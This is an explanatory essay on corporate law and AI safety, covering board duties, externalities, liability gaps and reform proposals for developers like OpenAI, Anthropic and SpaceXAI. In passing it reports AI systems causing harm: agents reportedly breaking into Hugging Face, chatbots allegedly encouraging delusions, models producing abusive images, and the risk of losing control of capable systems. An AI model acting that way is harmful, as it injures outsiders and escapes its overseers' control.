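# How AI Developer Boards Should Weigh Safety Risks to Third Parties

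## What a board decides, and who bears the risk

The leading American AI developers are corporations or parts of corporations, and the law puts a board of directors in charge of each corporation. Directors owe their legal duties to the corporation and its stockholders, but the systems they oversee can harm people who have no dealings with the company. What directors must or may do for those people depends on the state where the company is incorporated, its legal form and the wording of its charter, the founding document it files with the state.

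Suppose a company's testers find that its newly trained model can sometimes help an unskilled user break into computer networks, and that its filters usually, but not always, prevent this. The chief executive wants to release the model now. The safety staff want to hold it back and improve the filters, but a rival will probably release something comparable in the meantime. OpenAI faced a broadly similar choice in September 2026, when it scrapped the release of its latest model amid security concerns, as CNA (2026) reported.

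An early release benefits stockholders, including employees who hold stock, and customers, who get a better tool. It can also benefit people who have no contract with the developer, such as a patient whose doctor reaches the right diagnosis with the model's help. If the filters fail, the loss falls on the owners of the networks, such as a hospital, and on the people whose records the hospital keeps. A stockholder who thinks the company is reckless can sell, and a customer can cancel. The hospital's patients have neither option, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk. They are third parties, people whom a company's conduct may harm even though they have neither invested in it nor made a contract with it.

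Economists call a harm or benefit to people other than the decision-maker an externality. The stolen records are a negative externality of the release, and the patient's better diagnosis is, at least partly, a positive one. A board that counts only the effects on the company's own finances leaves out both. When the omitted harms outweigh the omitted benefits, the board will tend to release too early.

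One traditional response is that governments should deal with these risks. The economist Milton Friedman argued that corporations should pursue profit and leave social goals to others. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out the reply of Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who doubt that regulation can ever make companies bear all the costs they impose. They add that preventing a harm is often cheaper than repairing it. For example, leaving coal unburned costs less than removing the pollution from the air afterwards. This second point matters a good deal for AI, because Friedman's position is most attractive where stockholders can spend the extra profit on undoing the damage, and no sum of money makes leaked medical records secret again. Still, the reply shows only that somebody should weigh the harm before the release. It does not settle whether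 that should be the directors, whom the public did not elect and who may profit from the release.

### Who can be hurt

Some of the harm falls on identifiable people. By February 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced investigations in several jurisdictions over its Grok model, which could produce sexualized images of children and intimate images of people who had not consented, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026). The person in such a picture may never have used Grok. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI faces several wrongful death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. Such cases can involve harm to users, who have dealt with the company, and to third parties whom users attack.

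Other organisations can also suffer losses, such as the hospital with the breached network or a publisher whose books a developer copied for training without permission. These losses can be large, but they usually leave records, and the victim often has lawyers who can estimate the amount.

The risks also include catastrophes affecting whole populations, for instance if a model helped someone start an epidemic or if people lost control of a very capable system. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* recalls that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has itself warned that AI could kill up to 8 billion people. That is nearly everyone alive, including the company's investors and directors, so directors have a selfish reason to be careful, but the prospect of a fortune could outweigh it. A director who would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death in exchange for a fortune would be accepting the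 same chance for billions of people who get no fortune. Abusive images turn up in complaints within days, but no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so a board has to estimate the danger from tests and arguments instead of past losses.

### What directors and officers do

In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves strategy and the largest commitments, and oversees the company. The officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior executives, run it day to day. Many directors serve part-time. KSL notes that one of the two members of the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board is also the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

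A release decision need not reach the board. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal advisory group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee of directors at the nonprofit that controls the company can halt the release. It is less clear who has the final say at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed about the company's prospectus, did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. Saying that "the board decides" is therefore partly shorthand, because the board often chooses who will decide, what that person must report and when the directors will step in, and is accountable for those choices.

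Directors owe two main fiduciary duties, which are the duties of people who manage something on behalf of others. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, so a director who votes on the release without opening the testers' report may breach it. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders and not for their own benefit. A director may breach that duty if she votes for the release because her own firm will sell the company the computing power. Delaware, where most of the leading developers are incorporated, holds officers to the same duties. In an ordinary corporation, directors and officers do not owe either duty to third parties such as the hospital.

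### What a court will punish

Courts seldom ask whether directors chose well. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that a board's decision should stand if the directors informed themselves, had no personal interest in the outcome and acted in good faith. This deference is reasonable because judges know less about the business than the directors do and see the decision only after it has gone wrong. Stockholders also want directors to take risks, because an investor with shares in many companies can absorb the failure of one.

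That last reason does not apply to third parties, since the hospital has no portfolio of successful releases to offset the harm from its breached network. The rule protects the decision anyway. It equally protects a board that reads the report, debates it and delays, because a stockholder who complains about the lost revenue will face the same presumption.

The usual way to take directors to court for harming their own company is a derivative suit, which Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes* defines as a suit that a shareholder brings against the directors on the company's behalf. The claim belongs to the company, so any damages go to it. The hospital cannot bring such a suit and would receive nothing if a shareholder won one. The shareholder generally seeks to recover what the company lost, so there is little to recover if a release injured thousands of outsiders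 but left the company richer. Outsiders can sometimes sue the company itself under the ordinary law of injury, but that claim concerns the company's conduct, not the directors' duties to it.

Small stockholders may not be able to sue either. A 2025 Texas statute lets certain corporations require stockholders to own as much as 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit. Jones Day (2026) describes an early test in which a man with 100 shares in Southwest Airlines objected to the end of its free baggage policy and sent the board a formal demand. The board then adopted the 3% threshold, and a federal court dismissed his suit because he owned too little stock. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has also adopted a 3% threshold. At its initial valuation of about $1.77 trillion, a stockholder would need roughly $53 billion in shares to sue, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse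 Door on Shareholders*.

Courts enforce a much lower standard than directors ought to meet. A director ought to read the safety report closely and press the testers on it, but one who only skims it will probably pay nothing. Delaware courts find a breach of the duty of care only where directors were grossly negligent, and even then Delaware lets a company's charter excuse them from paying damages.

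The gap varies by state. Delaware judges can sometimes intervene on grounds of fairness, and The Texas Lawbook cites their principle, from *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries*, that an unfair act does not become acceptable just because it is legally possible. Texas judges have less room to intervene. According to Deminor, which funds investors' lawsuits and so has an interest in the matter, directors there are liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct, acts beyond the company's legal powers or knowing violations of law. If that reading is right, carelessness about a safety report would not be enough to make a director liable.

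### Four questions that people confuse

Disputes about what boards owe to outsiders often run together four questions, which can have different answers at the same company:

- What must the board consider? If directors have to look at harm to outsiders, a board that never asks about the hospital has failed in its duty, even if the release turns out well.
- What may it consider? Directors might be free to delay for the hospital's sake, at some cost to stockholders, without any obligation to do so.
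- How much weight does each thing get? A board can spend an afternoon on the risk to hospitals and then let one week of extra revenue outweigh it.
- Who can enforce the answer? A duty to take account of the hospital is worth less to the hospital if only stockholders can go to court over it.

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit form, must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. They have to consider the hospital, but how heavily they weigh it is largely up to them, and stockholders hold the right to sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that some scholars think the form is nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who take outsiders into account. That is mostly right about what directors may consider,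 but on paper PBCs and ordinary corporations differ in what directors must consider. OpenAI's charter goes further on safety and security issues, where directors may consider only the company's mission.

The familiar claim that directors must maximize profit has the same problem. It is about how much weight directors must give profit, but the evidence for it is often about enforcement. Stockholders elect the board and bring the lawsuits, so the board has reason to please them. Hart and Zingales think the belief itself does damage, because boards wrongly suppose they have a duty to maximize share value and so drift towards profit even when no hostile bidder is threatening to buy the company.

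### The developers' legal forms in December 2026

| Developer | Company whose board is responsible | Legal form | Shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware public benefit corporation | Not publicly traded |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | Delaware public benefit corporation | Nasdaq, since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet Inc. | Ordinary Delaware corporation (annual report for 2024) | Nasdaq |
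| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc. | Ordinary Delaware corporation (annual report for 2024) | Nasdaq |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX) | Ordinary Texas corporation | Nasdaq |

Anthropic closed its initial public offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI may follow. Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready to go public in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026).

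The xAI entry has changed most. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that the company merged with SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July. The relevant board is now SpaceX's. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, according to a Fortune (2026) article on its share offering, and its *Form 10-Q* (2026) confirms that it remains a Texas corporation. The relevant board may change again, since SpaceX is discussing a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, though they had not agreed to one by 3 December, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026).

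Outside investors have little control over who sits on the board at any of the five companies. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a trust that has no financial stake but can elect most of the board. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that Musk can determine who sits on the company's board through shares with ten votes each. The founders of Alphabet and Meta held similar voting majorities when those companies filed their 2024 reports. An outside investor who wants any of these companies to release models faster or more slowly mostly has to persuade whoever chooses the directors.

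## How much of the harm to outsiders becomes a cost to the company

A board that cares only about money may still protect the hospital and its patients if harming them would be expensive for the company. If every outsider injured by a release could recover the full loss from the developer, such a board would give that loss the same weight as one of the company's own. Economists call this internalizing an externality. In practice, companies pay for only some of the harm they do to outsiders, and they could pay for only a small fraction of the largest harms.

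A prospectus exists to warn investors, so a harm to outsiders belongs in it only insofar as it might also hurt the company, through a lawsuit, a fine, an uninsured loss, or the departure of customers or staff. That purpose limits how much the filing should say about the risks to everyone else, although Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company told the public so little about them.

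### Suing the developer

The largest group of claims by outsiders concerns a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. One complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for planning gun violence eight months earlier, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account without telling the police, and she opened another. Seven victims' families sued in April, and thirty people who were at the school sued in September. British Columbia has also sued and wants OpenAI to pay for a new school building, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

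These plaintiffs are very sympathetic, but they still have a lot to prove. American courts generally do not require anyone to protect strangers from someone else's crime, although there are exceptions. If the court finds such a duty, the plaintiffs must also show that a report to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack in February 2026. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the conversations fell short of the "imminent and credible" risk that would have justified a report.

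Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's own files. The September complaints allege that safety staff recommended telling the police and that the public relations team overruled them, which OpenAI denies. On 3 December a federal judge in California refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret, apart from passages such as advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The parties are still disputing which country should hear the case. OpenAI wants it heard in Canada, but British Columbia replied in November that the most important evidence is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026). The choice could affect how much OpenAI pays, since suing in California may bring larger payouts, according to Engadget.

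The hospital in the release example would be worse off, because it may never find out which model the intruder used or whether the intruder would have got in without one. Harm by AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, is even harder to attribute to anyone. The 2026 paper *Acting with AI* points out that the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it.

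Other cases bear less directly on outsiders. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits over psychological harm and suicide among ChatGPT users, according to the National Law Review. At least one claim in the group comes from an outsider's estate. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Suzanne Adams's son killed her, and her estate alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the attorneys general of eight states sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. That theory fits parents who relied on those claims better than it fits outsiders who never read them, though the complaints also raise agents that commit computer crimes.

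Many harms never lead to a lawsuit. If the stolen records cost each of a million patients $50 in time and worry, the total is $50 million, but no patient will hire a lawyer over $50. A class action can combine these claims if the patients' losses are similar enough and a court accepts that worry counts as an injury.

Most suits that go ahead end in a settlement, which costs the company money but may leave the law unchanged. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes how the judge let the claims proceed without deciding whether a chatbot is legally a "product", and the parties then settled. The next family to sue will have to argue that question again. The size of a settlement also depends on what offer the claimant can afford to refuse, so it may be much less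 than the harm.

### Fines, insurance, customers and staff

Fines avoid some of these difficulties because a government can collect them without finding every victim. But legislators usually set the maximum fine in advance, and it may be unrelated to the damage. The EU's AI Act, for example, caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

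Insurance could show directors the cost of carelessness before anyone gets hurt, if insurers charge careless developers more. The company then pays a regular premium instead of bearing a rare loss. This requires an insurer that can judge the developer's precautions and pay the claim. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could create losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

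Customers punish a company mostly for what it does to them. A programmer whose coding assistant works perfectly loses nothing when the same model helps someone attack a hospital, and would switch only out of concern for strangers or for appearances. Staff may be a stronger check, since a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers and some of them joined because they worry about safety. But staff often hold stock, so they also profit from an early release.

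One developer's mistake can also damage the reputations of others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. A careful developer would then bear some of the cost of a rival's mistake, and the rival would not bear the full cost.

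### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose that none of this went wrong, and that courts identified every victim and ordered full payment. A company can still pay only what it has. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the whole of a judgment "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects the care that people take. In slightly different notation, his argument needs four quantities:

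- *x* is what the company spends on care, here including the profit it gives up by waiting.
- *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care. It falls as *x* rises, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.
- *H* is the harm if the accident happens.
- *W* is the most that the company can pay.

Society's total expected cost is the cost of care plus the chance of the accident times the harm, so society would choose *x* to minimize

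*x* + *p*(*x*) · *H*.

The company pays whichever is smaller, the harm or everything it has, so it minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*H*, *W*).

The formulas are identical as long as *W* is at least as large as *H*. When the harm exceeds *W*, the company treats it as if it were only *W*. In Shavell's example, someone with assets of $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident exactly like a $30,000 one.

The company stops spending more on care when another dollar would reduce its own expected payments by less than a dollar. If *W* is a twenty-fifth of *H*, the last dollar it spends still prevents about $25 in expected harm to outsiders. Shavell showed that when the injurer must pay for every accident, care rises with assets, and someone with few enough assets takes no care at all. The same gap between what a company can lose and the harm it can cause also distorts the decision to go ahead at all. In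 Shavell's example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses because the utility has only $100 million to lose.

Limited liability keeps *W* down for a corporation. Stockholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but victims normally cannot claim the stockholders' houses or other investments. Without that protection, few people would buy shares in companies they do not control, and anything on the scale of a leading AI developer would be difficult to finance. But limited liability also leaves losses above the company's assets with the victims, or with taxpayers if the government steps in.

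Shavell's model is about individuals, though he noted in a 2005 version that many but not all of its conclusions should carry over to firms. A director may fear disgrace or worry about the hospital, and *W* includes neither concern. Executives may also fear bankruptcy more than stockholders with many other investments do. The model describes how far financial incentives alone will move a board, and real boards may behave better than that.

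### The release example in numbers

In the worst case, attackers use the model to disable hospitals, banks and power stations across several countries, doing $5 trillion of harm. Releasing the model now carries a 0.2% chance of this. Holding it back to improve the filters cuts the chance to 0.1% and costs $3 billion. After such a disaster, the company could pay at most $200 billion.

| | Society | Company |
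| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss if it releases now | $10 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Expected loss if it delays | $5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Expected loss avoided by delaying | $5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Cost of delaying | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Net effect of delaying | $2 billion gain | $2.8 billion loss |

This invented example counts the company's $3 billion cost as a cost to society as well. That overstates the cost to society if rivals would pick up the lost sales, and may understate it if customers would go without something valuable. Either way, the delay avoids $5 billion in harm, only $0.2 billion of which would have fallen on the company.

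The delay costs $3 billion, so avoiding a 0.1% chance of disaster would justify it financially only if the company had at least $3 trillion at stake. Only a handful of companies have ever been worth that much. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion. If its stockholders stood to lose $1 trillion, avoiding that 0.1% chance would be worth $1 billion to them, a third of what the delay costs. Victims could not collect the whole $1 trillion, because a company's market value depends on expected profits that would largely disappear after the disaster.

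Making damage easier to prove in court would change little when the harm is $5 trillion. Even if victims proved only 5% of it, the $250 billion owed would bankrupt the company. By contrast, if a hospital lost $50 million in a breach, the company could easily pay, but the hospital would have difficulty proving its claim.

Whether a harm in the trillions is realistic remains a matter of judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. Catastrophe included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the company in the example could pay for some catastrophes. The estimate is an average of opinions about unprecedented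 events and deserves little weight as a forecast. The experts also judged AI developers and governments to be the most responsible for these risks, and users and the public to be the most exposed to them.

### How outside claims shape directors' duties

The discussion so far has treated harm to outsiders as an expected expense for the company. Martin Petrin, a corporate law professor, thinks this harm also changes directors' legal duties. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) notes the lack of court decisions on what directors owe their companies when it comes to AI. Courts have said more about what companies owe people hurt by AI, and he argues that boards should use those decisions as a guide to their own duties.

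The decisions Petrin collects are based on the company's conduct rather than on any wrongdoing by the AI itself. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. In *Garcia*, the judge found that releasing the chatbot had created a foreseeable risk and therefore a duty to take precautions. Another court indicated that Workday, which sells employers software for screening job applicants, might be liable to the applicants themselves. OpenAI, however, defeated a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT. Petrin infers that courts will not hold a developer liable merely for releasing a system that can make mistakes, but will consider the developer's warnings and the care it took.

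A director can learn from this which harms are foreseeable and what precautions a court may expect. Lawsuits also put directors on notice. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Petrin quotes the Harvard professor John Coates, who asked what the boards of Meta and Alphabet would do with this finding. If they did nothing and similar injuries continued, stockholders might accuse them of ignoring a warning, which can breach the duty of oversight.

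This mechanism is probably strongest for harms like those to young users, which are frequent and already in the courts. It is much weaker for disasters that have never happened, which Petrin accepts may be difficult to foresee. It can also lead boards to choose measures that protect the company but not outsiders. For example, an on-screen warning may protect the company in court, but a hospital that doesn't use the product won't see it.

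In *Corporate Accountability for AI*, Petrin describes the remaining gaps in the law on outsiders' claims as probably narrow. He has in mind cases where everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable, or where an offence requires an intention that no human had. He suggests filling these gaps with duties that fall on the company as a whole, so that victims need not find one employee who was at fault. Shavell's model concerns a different gap, where the company is plainly at fault but cannot pay.

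### Proposals to close the gap

The most familiar proposal is strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. Victims would no longer have to prove what went wrong inside the company. The EU has moved partway toward this with a revised directive on defective products, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims still have to show a defect and a causal link, and only individuals can claim, so the patients might have a case but the hospital would not.

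Petrin opposes strict liability for AI in general because the danger varies so much between uses, though he would consider it for particular applications. A developer that paid for every injury its models caused, but earned nothing from patients whose doctors used them to reach the right diagnosis, might also hold back models that do more good than harm.

Strict liability doesn't change the limit on what a company can pay, and Shavell found that this limit weakens the incentive to take care more under strict liability than under negligence, where a careful company owes nothing. The table assumes that the company pays whenever the disaster happens. If a court would instead call the early release negligent and the delay reasonable, delaying would remove the company's whole expected payment of $0.4 billion, and the stake at which delay breaks even would fall from $3 trillion to $1.5 trillion.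 The disadvantage is that the company would owe nothing for the 0.1% risk that remains after the delay, so it might release a model that society would rather it never released.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for near misses, meaning incidents that do modest harm but show that something far worse could have happened. These would let courts collect while the company can still pay. Suppose the early release also carries a 10% chance of a near miss, and delaying halves that chance too. The disaster would leave $4.8 trillion in damages unpaid, so a 0.2% chance of it means $9.6 billion in expected unpaid damages. A court that charged $96 billion for each near miss would recover the same amount on average. Delaying would then save the company $4.8 billion in expected damages on top of the original $0.2 billion, for the full $5 billion.

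The calculation depends on the 0.2% estimate, and two honest experts could differ by a factor of a hundred. The US Supreme Court has also made it hard to defend punitive damages of more than about nine times the ordinary damages, whereas in this example a near miss that did $1 billion of harm would attract ninety-six times as much. The threat of paying billions for each discovery might also discourage companies from looking for near misses. Anthropic did look after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It searched its own test records and disclosed three intrusions that it had not noticed before, according to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*.

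Compulsory insurance would make an insurer's money available to compensate outsiders, as well as the company's own. If the premium equalled the expected loss, full insurance against the $5 trillion disaster would cost $10 billion with an early release and $5 billion after a delay, so the lower premium would cover the cost of the delay. But no insurer could pay a claim that large. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power, and since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can get. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) credits the cap with getting money to victims quickly, but notes that it does not limit the harm itself.

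Insurance can even reduce a developer's incentive to take care. If insurers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, they must charge both the same, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concluded that it may then be better to require companies to hold minimum assets. Such a requirement would shut out careful small developers, and no realistic minimum would approach $5 trillion.

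Shavell's 1986 paper also considers penalties that do not depend on the company's wealth. Prison can deter an executive even when the company has no assets left to lose, and the Tech Policy Press article proposes a new corporate offence for preventable harm by autonomous systems. A regulator could also require better filters before release, which would solve the problem in the example without anyone having to pay $5 trillion. The regulator would need to know which filters work, however, and companies hold much of that knowledge.

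## What the board of an ordinary company may and must consider

If a release leads to a catastrophe, the developer will pay for only a small part of the damage. Delaware law doesn't require the board of an ordinary corporation, such as Alphabet or Meta, to consider the rest. Directors must try to increase the corporation's long-term value for its stockholders. They may protect third parties if they believe that this will eventually benefit stockholders, and courts seldom second-guess that belief.

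### Stockholders as the end, others as the means

The Delaware opinion *In re Trados* (2013) contains one of the fullest statements of the rule. Judge Travis Laster explained that directors must maximize long-term value for the people with the residual claim, meaning a claim to whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. Directors may consider other groups "only instrumentally", as a means to that end. The case concerned the 2005 sale of Trados, a software company in which venture capital funds held preferred stock that gave them first claim on the money from a sale. The funds and the managers took everything, the common stockholders received nothing, and one of them sued. Laster found the sale fair because the common stock had been worthless before it.

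The word "long-term" gives directors wide discretion. Higher wages and gifts to charity reduce this year's profit, but directors may approve both if they expect the company to earn more later as a result. They don't have to obey stockholders who would rather have the money now.

The usual defence of the rule is that other groups can protect themselves by contract. A lender can charge a risky company more interest and an employee can ask for severance pay, but stockholders get only what is left, so they depend on the directors' loyalty. This argument is reasonable for people who bargain with the company. The hospital never had a chance to bargain, so it has to rely on regulation and tort law, which leave gaps in its protection.

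### A costly delay and its business reason

In the release example, delay costs the company $3 billion and saves it $0.2 billion in expected damages. The directors could still think delay will be profitable, because banks may prefer to buy from a cautious developer, good engineers may stay, and legislators may leave the company alone. These benefits are hard to quantify, but a court applying the business judgment rule wouldn't ask for a figure. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge wrote that under this rule he would not question rational judgments about how helping others ultimately benefits stockholders.

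A dispute at Disney gives an idea of how far this protection goes. In 2022, after a backlash from its staff over its earlier approach, the company publicly opposed a Florida bill restricting classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. The state then took control of the special district around Disney's theme park. Kenneth Simeone, a stockholder, asked for internal records to investigate whether the directors had breached their duties. He needed only a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing, the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law, but he did not show one. In *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company* (2023), the judge found that he was merely criticizing a business decision, and that a board may reasonably connect its employees' concerns with long-term value.

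It helped that Disney's full board had held a special meeting on the subject. The judge also had other grounds for refusing access to the records, including that the stated purposes were really those of Simeone's lawyers, and she did not rule on liability. Still, a stockholder who objected to a delayed release would probably fail too, as long as the directors had discussed their reasons.

Directors are in a much weaker position if they openly say they aren't trying to benefit stockholders. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist, the classified advertising company, and later set up a competing service. The other two stockholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, controlled the board. They adopted a poison pill, which makes it ruinously expensive for anyone to acquire more than a set amount of stock. In practice, it stopped eBay from selling its whole stake to a single buyer. The two men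 said they feared that after their deaths a new owner would abandon craigslist's culture of public service and try to make more money from the site. They sincerely believed that craigslist should not try to maximize stockholders' wealth.

The judge admired this attitude but held that it was incompatible with running a for-profit corporation that had accepted eBay as an investor. He cancelled the poison pill and a share issue that had cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, just below the 25% it needed to be sure of electing a director. But he upheld a change to the election of directors that also meant eBay could no longer be sure of electing one, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson.

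The case offers only limited guidance for a safety decision. Poison pills can protect directors from removal, so the judge applied a stricter test than the business judgment rule and required the two directors to justify their pill. He also found that their real motive was to punish eBay for competing with craigslist. He did not order craigslist to start charging for its free ads, and eBay had not asked him to.

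Even so, directors who announced that they were giving up $3 billion for outsiders, with no expected benefit to stockholders, would give a plaintiff evidence of bad faith. A charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. Boards therefore have an incentive to describe a moral decision in commercial terms. That is fine for a director who believes both the moral and the commercial reasons. But a director who votes for a delay on commercial grounds she doesn't believe breaches her duty of loyalty, although a stockholder would find that very hard to prove.

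### When the company is for sale

A long-term business reason can also disappear because the stockholders are about to leave, as happened in 1985 at Revlon, the cosmetics company. Laster (2024), in *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al*, a later case about Meta, recounts how Revlon's board resisted a hostile bid from Pantry Pride partly by giving stockholders notes, a form of debt, in exchange for some of their shares. The notes then fell in value. Pantry Pride said it would beat any offer from Forstmann Little, an investment firm. The board still agreed to sell the company to Forstmann, which promised to support the notes, and granted it terms that helped to shut Pantry Pride out.

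The Delaware Supreme Court held that Revlon's directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they had decided to sell the company for cash, their job was to get the best price. Keeping lenders happy can help a company that will need to borrow again, but stockholders who have sold their shares will not benefit.

Suppose two bidders offer cash for an AI developer. One offers $50 billion and plans to disband the safety team, while the other offers $48 billion and promises to keep it. If both deals are equally likely to close, the directors must choose the $50 billion offer over the other, whatever they think will happen to hospitals afterwards. They may refuse both offers if they honestly believe the company is worth more in the long run on its own.

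The Revlon rule applies when a company is sold for cash or when control passes to a single owner. It generally does not apply when two widely held companies merge by exchanging shares. At Alphabet and Meta the founders have the votes to block a sale, so the rule matters more for smaller developers that a larger company might buy.

### The suit over Meta's effect on the economy

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that directors who served their stockholders properly would have to protect almost everyone. Sensible investors diversify, and institutions, most of them broadly diversified, held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares. The return on a broad portfolio depends mainly on the whole economy and much less on Meta. McRitchie therefore said that a board that owes its duties to "the corporation and its stockholders" must not raise Meta's profits by methods that cost the rest of the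 economy more than Meta gains.

He alleged that Meta had done this. He said its own research linked Instagram to worse body image for one in three teenage girls, but the company took no action because young users were vital to its revenue. He also said it had changed Facebook in a way that promoted misinformation and angry posts, and had spent too little on keeping human traffickers off its platforms. Meta's board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety. McRitchie replied that the company had spent $44 billion on share buybacks in 2021.

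McRitchie also claimed that the directors had a conflict of interest. Mark Zuckerberg held about $67.6 billion of Meta stock, and the company expected its outside directors to hold at least $750,000 each, so they gained when Meta prospered at other companies' expense. If the court had agreed, the directors would have lost the protection of the business judgment rule and would have had to prove that their decisions were fair. As a more modest option, McRitchie proposed that the court try out the new duty on companies large enough to affect the whole economy.

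The directors admitted that they ran Meta for Meta's own value and said that Delaware law required it. Laster assumed the factual allegations were true, as a judge must at that stage, but dismissed the suit in April 2024. *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors' Fiduciary Duties* (2024), by Orrick, the firm that defended Meta, describes the question as new to the Delaware courts.

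Laster relied heavily on the word "its". The Delaware Supreme Court has repeatedly described directors' duties as running to a corporation and its stockholders. He took this to mean stockholders as owners of that one company, so directors can ignore a stockholder's other roles. In *Nemec v. Shrader*, a company bought back retired executives' shares at $162.46 each just before a sale worth about $700 a share. The Supreme Court held that the directors had owed the retirees no fiduciary duty over the buyback, because the company had a contractual right to make it. Laster reasoned that if directors needn't consider a stockholder's interests as a former employee, they needn't consider her interests as an investor in other companies either.

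Merger cases supported the same conclusion. When one listed company buys another, a diversified investor may own shares in both, so what she gains from a high price as a seller she loses as a buyer. Courts nevertheless ask whether the price was good for the sellers, not whether the deal helped the economy. They also tend to trust a director more if she owns a lot of the company's stock, whereas under McRitchie's theory they should trust her less. Laster traced this focus on the single company back to the early nineteenth century. As a trial judge, he could not have overturned the Supreme Court's decisions.

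### Laster on externalities

Laster thought externalities were McRitchie's strongest point and called them "a serious concern". But he thought regulation was the right remedy and state corporate law was a poor one. Delaware has only about a million people, and a company that disliked a new duty could incorporate elsewhere. SpaceX moved to Texas that year, though for other reasons. Delaware can still forbid directors to break the law for profit, which makes other governments' regulations more effective.

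This is a good argument about what one small state can achieve. But it helps the hospital only if some government regulates the release, and Laster did not claim that one always will.

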